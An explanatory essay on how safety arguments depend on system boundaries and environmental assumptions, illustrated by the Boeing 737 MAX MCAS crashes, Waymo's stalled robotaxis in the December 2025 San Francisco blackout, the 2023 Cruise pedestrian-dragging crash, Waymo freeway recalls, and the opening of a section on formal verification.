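# System boundaries in AI safety arguments and the harms that cross them

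## What a system boundary is in a safety argument

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to use. Manufacturers write such arguments for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and AI developers now write them for driverless taxis and large AI models. The writers examine one particular thing, the system, and take certain facts about the rest of the world for granted. The system boundary is the line between what they examine and what they only assume. A safety argument can be right about everything inside the boundary and still fail to prevent harm that starts outside it.

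### The system and its environment

The environment is everything outside the boundary that affects the system or that the system affects. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) lists the floors, shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers as the environment of the software that runs a lift. For an aircraft's control software, the list includes the airframe, the surrounding air, the runway and the pilot. The pilot is part of the environment because the software's developers have to take the pilot as given.

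The analyst chooses where to draw a system's boundary. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, describes a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and recommends including the parts over which the designers have some control. For example, people may die if a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material while the wind is blowing towards a nearby town. Engineers cannot control the wind, and may have had no say over the town, but they can control the release. The release is therefore the hazard, which the handbook defines as a state of the system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. By this definition, a chemical plant that leaks while the wind carries the fumes out to sea has been in a hazardous state, even though nobody got hurt.

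Usage of the term "hazard" varies. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on long experience with critical systems such as flight control. They place hazards in the environment because, they argue, talk of safety makes no sense without one. They point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since on either account harm requires both a system and some outside conditions. But the handbook's usage has the practical advantage of separating what designers can prevent from what they can only make assumptions about.

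An environmental assumption is a statement about the environment that the argument needs to be true but does not itself establish. A safety case is the written form of the whole thing, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. (Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the broader term "assurance case"; AI researchers have taken up both.)

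*Defining system scope*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, states that the assurance process will not consider anything outside the system definition and that responsibility for it lies elsewhere. This division of labour is reasonable and probably unavoidable, because no team can analyse the whole world. But it only works if someone else has actually taken responsibility for what is left out, and drawing a boundary does not ensure that.

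Developers also tend to draw the system boundary tightly. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, most developers of medical AI have bounded their systems very narrowly to reduce complexity. A breast-screening algorithm, for example, is then described as a function that takes in mammograms and outputs a likelihood of cancer. If it is trained on patients in Britain's National Health Service and then used on patients in the United States, its performance tends to drop quickly. The narrow description leaves out the patient population, which is part of the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby identify narrow boundaries as a cause of failure in complex systems generally, where engineers draw the line around the equipment or the algorithm and leave out the people and organisations that deliver the service.

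That is hard to reconcile with the handbook's advice to include what the designers control, because designers control the algorithm but mostly don't control the hospital. The solution is to keep the tight boundary if the analysis needs it, and to have a named person check each assumption about what lies outside it.

### Safety claims are conditional

Every safety claim has the underlying form *if the environment satisfies A, the system satisfies G*, where A is the set of assumptions about the environment and G is the guarantee, such as "the car stops before it hits anything". In everyday speech, people tend to say "safe" when they mean "safe if A".

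The form comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a program is supposed to achieve. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked it out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave summarizes the paper as showing that requirements are only about the environment. For example, a customer wants the lift to arrive at the right floor and doesn't particularly care what the controller's memory contains. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary taken from the paper, defines the form's three parts. A requirement describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge, or a domain assumption, describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. A specification is a property that supports the requirement and that programmers can implement directly.

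Jackson writes the relation between the three in one line:

$$E, S \vdash R$$

E is the description of the environment, S is the specification and R is the requirement. The symbol in the middle means that R follows logically from E and S together. Jackson requires that R follow without any further knowledge of the environment. If an engineer needs another fact to complete the deduction, that fact belongs in E, where others can see it and dispute it. With E as A and R as G, the conditional above holds for any machine that meets S.

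His lift example shows how much the argument depends on E. The sensor at each floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car coasts 8 inches after the motor switches off. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. If wear lets the car coast 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high and passengers trip on the step. The program still meets its specification, S, so no amount of testing it against S would reveal the fault.

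Some parts of E deserve more trust than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, the computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde separates the properties that natural laws guarantee from two kinds of assumption. A domain hypothesis is a factual claim that might be wrong, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees. An expectation prescribes behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. He treats expectations specially because making them true may require procedures and documents for people to follow. In automated driving, engineers write down part of A as the operational design domain, which lists the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the vehicle. Expectations about what people will do are harder to specify this way.

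### What doubt about an assumption does to a risk figure

A conditional claim often comes with a number attached, say a one-in-a-million chance of harm. That number is conditional too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. An expert who calculates a probability has calculated it on the supposition that the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability that people care about, one has to add in the cases where the argument is unsound. An argument that rests on a false assumption is one kind of unsound argument, so the same arithmetic works for a safety claim and its environment. Write H for "harm occurs" and A for "the environmental assumptions hold":

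$$P(H) = P(H \mid A)\,P(A) + P(H \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose the safety analysis puts P(H | A) at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the assumptions fail and a 10% chance of harm if they do. These numbers are made up to keep the example simple.

$$P(H) = 0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.10 \times 0.01 \approx 0.001$$

The risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the stated figure, and 99.9% of it comes from cases in which the assumptions fail. Making the system ten times safer under the stated conditions would leave the total at about one in 1,000, while halving the chance that the assumptions fail would halve the risk. For the assumptions to add no more risk than the stated one in a million, P(not A) would have to fall to one in 100,000, and few people could honestly claim that much confidence about how drivers or patients will behave.

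The 1% can be a frequency, as when the road is icy on one trip in a hundred, or it can express doubt about a fact that doesn't change from trip to trip, as when engineers are 99% sure that drivers notice a certain warning light. The formula gives the same average either way, but the pattern of harm differs. Icy roads cause a small, steady number of accidents. If drivers in general don't notice the light, every car of that model carries the 10% risk from the day it goes on sale.

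The worked example in Ord and colleagues starts from a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. This raises the estimate to just over one in a million. As evidence on error rates, they cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that scientists would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal got the scrutiny that top journals get. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. A one percent chance of error in a whole safety argument therefore looks, if anything, low. The probability of harm if an assumption fails is much less certain. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it in their main case, the risk of disaster from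 particle colliders.

When a safety argument puts a risk at one in a billion, there is almost no room for the true risk to be lower, so practically any error in the argument pushes the estimate up. For middling probabilities, an error could mean the true risk is higher or lower than stated, but the correction hardly matters (Ord and colleagues give the example of 10% becoming 10.001%).

Another worry is that the doubt never goes away, since any new argument might also be flawed. Ord and colleagues accept this but answer that independent arguments still reduce the doubt. They point to a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who argued that any microscopic black holes the machine made would decay rapidly. Giddings and Mangano also considered what would happen if they did not, using the long survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars as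 evidence, so their case for safety would keep some support even if the assumption of rapid decay were wrong.

Some of the historical errors that Ord and colleagues collect are errors about where to draw the system boundary. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had the right theory, but their model of the reactions left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied the bulk of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, ran for five years on a flawed safety report. The report treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, although observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Correcting this flaw lowered the estimated risk from about two in a billion per year to under one in a trillion. A flaw in a safety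 argument removes the support for its risk estimate, but doesn't show that the machine is dangerous.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an example of all this from a mature industry with a strict regulator. Its new, larger engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up when it was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

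Boeing knew that MCAS might activate wrongly and assessed that hazard. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs that assessment. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, not just the MAX, and FAA guidance supported them.

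In van Lamsweerde's terms these are expectations. In the conditional form, A is "the pilots respond at once and correctly" and G is "a wrong activation does not endanger the aircraft". Boeing relied on A to class the hazard as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class mattered more than any single number because it determined how demanding the safety requirements on the supporting equipment would be. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the rule that no single fault in a civil aircraft may cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had classed a wrong activation as catastrophic, a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger it would have been very hard to defend.

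Boeing tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Nothing else was wrong with the simulated aircraft. Boeing told the NTSB that the test was about the response to the movement, regardless of its cause, so nobody simulated a cause.

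In service, false sensor readings activated MCAS. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. After the crew raised the flaps for the last time, the stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few movements. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the sensors differed by 59 degrees. That crew, unlike Lion Air's, used the cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The recorded data suggest that the switches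 were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The simulator tests measured how pilots respond when the stabiliser moves, but the safety argument depended on how they respond when a sensor has failed. That situation is worse because the fault that creates the emergency also sets off misleading alarms in the cockpit. Neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its tests included this path from the sensor through the alerts to the pilots' attention.

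On the Lion Air aircraft's preceding flight, a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely. They countered several trim movements before they worked out what was happening. The captain used the cutout switches, set them back to normal, saw the problem return and cut the trim out again. The crew recovered, but not in the way Boeing had assumed. The NTSB found that pilots' responses differed from Boeing's assumptions on this flight and both accident flights. It based its findings on preliminary accident reports, and it acknowledged that design, training and previous experience all affect how a crew responds. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, stressed that it did not analyse the actions of the pilots in the accidents.

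The NTSB's recommendations would in effect move the system boundary. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly be required to consider every alert that might accompany that failure. This would apply to the MAX and all other US-certified transport aircraft. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop tested methods for checking such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

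Bloomfield and Rushby regard the MCAS crashes as an egregious example of a typical kind of failure. They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that an implementation meets its safety requirements. They trace "all modern aircraft failures" to an earlier step, where engineers check whether the requirements deal with all the hazards. Taken literally, that is too sweeping, and they presumably mean failures in the design of critical systems. Even so, their claim suggests that aircraft engineers, who are among the most careful, have learned to get the part inside the boundary right.

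### Five ways a boundary fails

"The environment was different from what they assumed" covers too many different mistakes to be much use. It helps to separate five.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet condition | The environment leaves the range that the argument assumed. | A ladder is stable on level ground, and someone stands it on a wet slope. |
| Unmodelled channel | The argument leaves out a path between the system and the environment. | A car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, and switching on the air conditioner speeds up the engine. |
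| Uncounted harm | People or things suffer harm that the argument does not measure. | A crash test scores injuries to the people in the car and ignores the cyclist outside it. |
| Feedback | The system's outputs change an environment that the argument held fixed. | A navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street until the street is jammed. |
| Shared failure | Many copies fail together from a common cause, where the argument treated them as independent. | Every house in a street has an electric pump to keep the cellar dry, and the storm that floods the cellars also cuts the power. |

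An unmet condition and an unmodelled channel break the claim "if A, then G" in different places. When a condition is unmet, A turns out to be false, whereas with an unmodelled channel A may be true but omits a fact needed to deduce G. Van Lamsweerde uses the handbrake example to argue that engineers sometimes have to study things that seem unrelated to the problem, such as the air conditioning when they are designing a brake controller.

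Uncounted harm is different in kind, because people can get hurt even when A is true and G holds. G leaves the harm out, and making the system more reliable does not correct that omission. With feedback, the system's own success makes A false. Jackson anticipated this when he required E to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and he warned that traffic patterns and human habits are hard to predict. In a shared failure, A holds for each copy taken alone, but it is a mistake to multiply the copies' small failure probabilities as though the copies had nothing in common. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise warn that a backup built to a different design probably helps, but that engineers cannot simply assume it fails independently of the original.

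A single case may show several of these. On the 737 MAX, the pilots' response fell outside the assumed range, an unmet condition, because of an unmodelled channel, the alarms that came from the same faulty sensor. The distinction affects the remedy, since someone who saw only the unmet condition would train pilots to react faster. After the first crash, the FAA ordered an expanded runaway-stabiliser procedure for the flight manual, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash came four months later.

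## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo carries paying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to cross intersections with dark traffic lights, and they crossed thousands that day. But some stopped to request confirmation from humans, who could not keep up, and the stationary cars got in the way of buses, fire crews and an ambulance. Most of the cars seem to have done roughly what Waymo intended.

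### What the cars' designers planned for

SAE International's J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a particular driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include roads, weather, geography, time of day and traffic. Waymo specifies part of its ODD with a map. The map it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, includes a Northern California expansion that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout.

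J3016 also covers what must happen when a car reaches the edge of its domain or something on it breaks. At level 3 of the standard's scale, the system drives, but a person in the car must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, which a car needs to drive with no one in the driver's seat, the system must handle the problem itself. If the trip can't continue, the system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car could stop in a parking space or on the hard shoulder, but the standard also allows it to stop in its current lane.

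The law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects to this latitude in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. For four years he has pushed for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car is arguably only level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not.

In remote assistance, a person somewhere else gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage. The car still does the driving, which distinguishes this from what J3016 calls remote driving. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC in written answers that its cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. In some cases, Waymo said, the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer, "which usually happens promptly".

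If the system is the car, a prompt answer from the assistants is an assumption about the environment. One could equally count the assistants as part of the system, since Waymo decides how many to have and the *STPA Handbook* advises including what the designers control. But anyone who tests a single car at a single junction takes the speed of the answer as given. Waymo had designed its cars for dark traffic lights, so it isn't obvious that the blackout took any car outside its domain.

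### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The best record comes from two filings with the CPUC. Waymo submitted its answers on 30 January 2026. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments. The sequence below draws on both filings.

| Time | What happened | Reported by |
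|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark. | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the electricity substation where the outage began, and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to bring cars back to the depot because its own facilities have lost power. | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual volume. | Waymo |
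| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. | SFMTA |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance. | SFMTA |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city messages robotaxi companies to avoid the area. | SFMTA |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher trying to get a Waymo car off Grant Avenue is still on hold. | SFMTA |
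| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance. | Both |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day. | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 of what the CPUC calls stoppage events, in which a car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, up to 64 by the city's estimate, someone had to go and retrieve the car. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, appears to have confused stops with vehicles when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

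Waymo's 96% includes every stop that ended with the car driving off, whether after three minutes or fifty. That makes it less reassuring than it sounds, because a fifty-minute stop could delay an ambulance behind the car far longer. The city could not check how long the stops lasted because Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential.

The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted repeated calls about the same incident once and excluded complaints that gave no location. About a quarter of the incidents involved more than one vehicle. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, but the city does not say what happened to the patient.

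Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. That day the city's emergency operators took 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

These counts are probably too low, as the city argues, because staff responding to the emergency had little time to write reports about robotaxis. First responders recorded moving cars out of the way in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of only two. But the city concedes that most of the extra emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, and that it can't easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. There is strong evidence for particular delays, such as the ambulance's, but any estimate of how much Waymo added to congestion across the city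 would be poorly supported.

A comparison of crash rates would show none of this. Waymo says that its technology outperforms human benchmarks and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). That could be entirely true even though the ambulance was 40 minutes late.

### How a queue builds up

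A simple calculation shows how cars that each work acceptably can jam a city together. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that Waymo's remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute and normally receive 15. Then a blackout raises the rate to 60. Write λ for the requests that arrive each minute and μ for the number that staff can clear. If λ is larger than μ and nobody is waiting at the start, the backlog B after t minutes, and the wait W for a car that joins the back of the queue, are

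$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t, \qquad W(t) = \frac{B(t)}{\mu}$$

The backlog grows by 60 − 40 = 20 requests a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting for an answer, and a new request takes 1,200 / 40 = 30 minutes to reach the front.

With these numbers, the problem would not show on ordinary days, because requests could more than double, from 15 a minute to 35, and staff would still answer almost at once. Delays begin only when requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, and they keep growing for as long as that continues. Even if the lights came back after an hour and requests fell to 15 a minute, staff would need another 48 minutes to clear the backlog, because they could reduce it by only 25 requests a minute. That fits the city's finding that reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, although people may also have been slow to report stopped cars.

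Doubling the number of cars without adding staff would make the queue four times as long after an hour of the blackout. Normal demand would rise to 30 requests a minute, which staff could still handle comfortably. In the blackout, 120 requests would arrive each minute and the backlog would grow by 80 a minute. After an hour, 4,800 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take two hours to get an answer.

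The example is too simple in at least two ways. A car that is already waiting doesn't send a second request, so the backlog can't exceed the number of cars, and Waymo's 829 cars could never have formed a queue of 1,200. But waiting cars can also cause more waiting, which the example leaves out. Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If one car is stuck behind another, there is little point in answering the rear car's request first, even if it came first.

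A tester might try to show that the service is safe by testing one car. Suppose that on an ordinary night the car reaches a dark junction, requests confirmation, receives it within seconds and drives on, and that it does this successfully 10,000 times. The result is sound, but it doesn't show how long the car would wait in a blackout, because the wait depends on how many other cars are requesting confirmation at the same moment. That number is a property of the fleet, so examining one car can't reveal it.

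Long-run averages don't help either. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each of 1,000 cars is stuck for 0.1% of the time. If the cars get stuck independently, on average one is stuck at any given moment, and the chance of finding more than ten stuck at once is about one in 100 million. But if a shared failure stops them, all 1,000 are stuck for the same nine hours of the year. Each car's record is the same in both cases, so detecting a shared failure requires looking at when the stops happen as well as how often.

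Smith makes much the same point without the arithmetic. Clearing a jam may require staff to free particular cars before others, which he thinks is hard under an approach that treats each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a broader system. He wrote soon after the blackout and labelled his explanations speculation. They included a loss of wireless communication, cars rejecting the advice they got, and poor handling of too many requests at once. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published later, on 23 December, supports the last explanation. It describes a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog.

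Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, was quoted in Fortune as saying that the event did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have problems. The queue gives this some support, because ten minutes into the surge only 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes.

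Koopman's distinction between software and management is not sharp, because Waymo wrote the rule that tells a car when to ask for confirmation, and a different rule would have produced fewer requests. The blog post said that the company had adopted these checks out of caution during its early deployment and was refining them "to match our current scale". This implies that the checks were reasonable for a small fleet but became a problem as the fleet grew.

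### What Waymo and the city each wanted to change

Waymo argued that not all of the 1,593 stops in its count had to do with crossing a dark junction, and that the total may include cars that stopped for heavy traffic, erratic drivers or an awkward merge. It added that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it got. Even some of the cars that staff had to fetch were parked out of the way.

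This is fair but incomplete. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, about 5,400 crossings would have involved no two-minute wait. Waymo cited its overall performance as a reason why the CPUC need not act, and wrote that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. But the smooth crossings do not help an ambulance stuck behind a car that has stopped.

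The company has since added internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there can account for the power cut and request help less often. In the example above, marking the region might cut requests from 60 a minute to 30, which would eliminate the queue. This could fully solve the problem in the next blackout, but it relies on staff knowing what kind of emergency they are facing. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when cars might need help with rubble, closed roads or crowds and might not be able to reach anyone.

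San Francisco wanted requirements that covered more than blackouts. It asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size, consult local agencies about them, share data on stops and rehearse the plans with the city when asked. The companies would update the plans as their fleets or service areas expanded. The city said it cared less about determining exactly what had happened in December than about what a much larger fleet might do in a much larger disaster.

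Its filing asks that these requirements "scale proportionally with fleet size". That may be too weak if it means only that staff numbers grow at the same rate as the fleet. If both the cars and the staff in the example doubled, the wait after an hour would still be 30 minutes, but 2,400 cars would be waiting on the same streets.

There had been warnings before the blackout. In June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without an effective response, and the problem was dealt with only after the mayor sent a text. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning for automated transport, and Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for plans that specifically accounted for remote assistants being overwhelmed.

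Outsiders still don't have the information they need to estimate μ. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that in January Waymo's representative declined to tell the CPUC how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company released its figures three weeks later. At a hearing in March, according to SFCTA, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had increased the training of its hotline dispatchers, but it would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or say when it would increase its capacity. Without that information, the city can't work out how large an emergency Waymo could handle.

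California's DMV updated its rules on 28 April 2026, in what a California State Assembly (2026) paper calls the most significant revision since driverless testing began in 2018. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that companies must now answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Sierra Daily News adds that the rules set new standards for remote staff. The rules implement a state law that predates the blackout, so the DMV was not simply reacting to it. Still, the regulator now checks the hotline and the people who answer it, whereas the city previously had no guarantee that anyone would pick up.

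*San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that traffic jams on 4 July 2026 brought further scrutiny. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards that would keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Robotaxis caused harm during the blackout by staying where they were, whereas two years earlier, a few streets away, a robotaxi operated by Waymo's rival Cruise had caused harm by moving.

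At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the car braked hard to a complete stop, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, dragging her forward. TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* gives the distance as 20 feet.

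KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the car tried to pull over because it had detected a collision. Getting out of traffic after a crash is normally good practice, and it is the sort of manoeuvre a level 4 system might use to reach a minimal risk condition under J3016, but it is unsafe if someone is under the car. In its recall notice, quoted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise acknowledged that the software could make the car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", for example after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and the remedy was a software update.

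The Cruise crash shows a problem with Smith's proposed minimum standard. A rule that a robotaxi must not stop in a live lane would have helped in the blackout, but the Cruise car was pulling out of a live lane when it dragged the pedestrian. A usable rule would need an exception for collisions, and probably several others. What counts as "minimal risk" depends on who is near the car, and the car may not detect them.

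According to the California DMV, Cruise met its officials the day after the crash but did not disclose the car's pullover maneuver, which had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused it. The DMV argued that this omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, with immediate effect.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

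Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. A freeway is in some ways simpler than a city street because it has no traffic lights and few pedestrians, but its layout changes whenever a crew closes a lane for construction.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which consists of information Waymo submitted, lists 13 cases from that spring. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational fixes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the second cause is right, then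 as with the Cruise car, a manoeuvre meant to avoid one danger took the cars into another.

All 13 cases fell on three dates. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will usually get it right or make a different mistake. Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the others that reach it are likely to misread it too. A risk estimate that treated the seven cases on 18 May as independent errors would therefore be misleading about how many cars might enter a construction site in one night.

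Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May, in effect shrinking the domain to exclude roads that its cars could not yet handle. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to any car that entered one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

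*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

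The DMV then barred Waymo from all California freeways, effective 11 November, because it found that repeated entries into construction zones, where people were working, posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's spokesman as saying that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, so the June remedy evidently had not satisfied the regulator. Waymo replied that the recent encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. Until then, it had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

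On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which together appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already finished the software update for this recall on 6 November. The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, which the company says its cars may enter in "unusual circumstances". Such circumstances may be unusual for any single trip, but a fleet of more than 4,000 cars makes so many trips that it will meet them fairly often.

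Claims Journal reports that federal investigators at NHTSA are also examining whether a different software fix worked. The update, from late 2025, was meant to make Waymo's cars wait for school buses that have stopped with their red lights flashing. Most of the violations took place after Waymo announced the fix.

The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California's freeway restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, and that the cars still operate on ordinary streets. As of 30 November 2026, Waymo had no final remedy for closed lanes and had not resumed freeway driving anywhere.

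## Formally verified software and the faults found outside the proof

Formal verification can show what a program does with every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Engineers state precisely what the program should do, describe the program and its surroundings in mathematics, and have a computer check a proof that the description meets the statement. No other method gives stronger evidence about the inside of a system boundary, and some researchers want to use it to guarantee that AI is safe. But verified programs still fail, usually because of something the proof left out.

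### What a machine-checked proof establishes

The specification is the statement of what the program should do. The model is a mathematical description of the program and whatever it relies on, such as the network. The proof is a chain of logical steps, each small enough for another program, the proof checker, to confirm mechanically. Because the checker examines every step, it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the proof.

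Suppose a programmer wants a routine that takes a list *a* and returns a list *b* with the same items in ascending order. Her first specification is

$$b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_m$$

A routine that returns an empty list, whatever the input, meets this specification, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output keep every item of the input. She can add that as a second condition, where count(*v*, *a*) is the number of times the value *v* appears in *a*:

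$$\text{count}(v, b) = \text{count}(v, a) \quad \text{for every value } v$$

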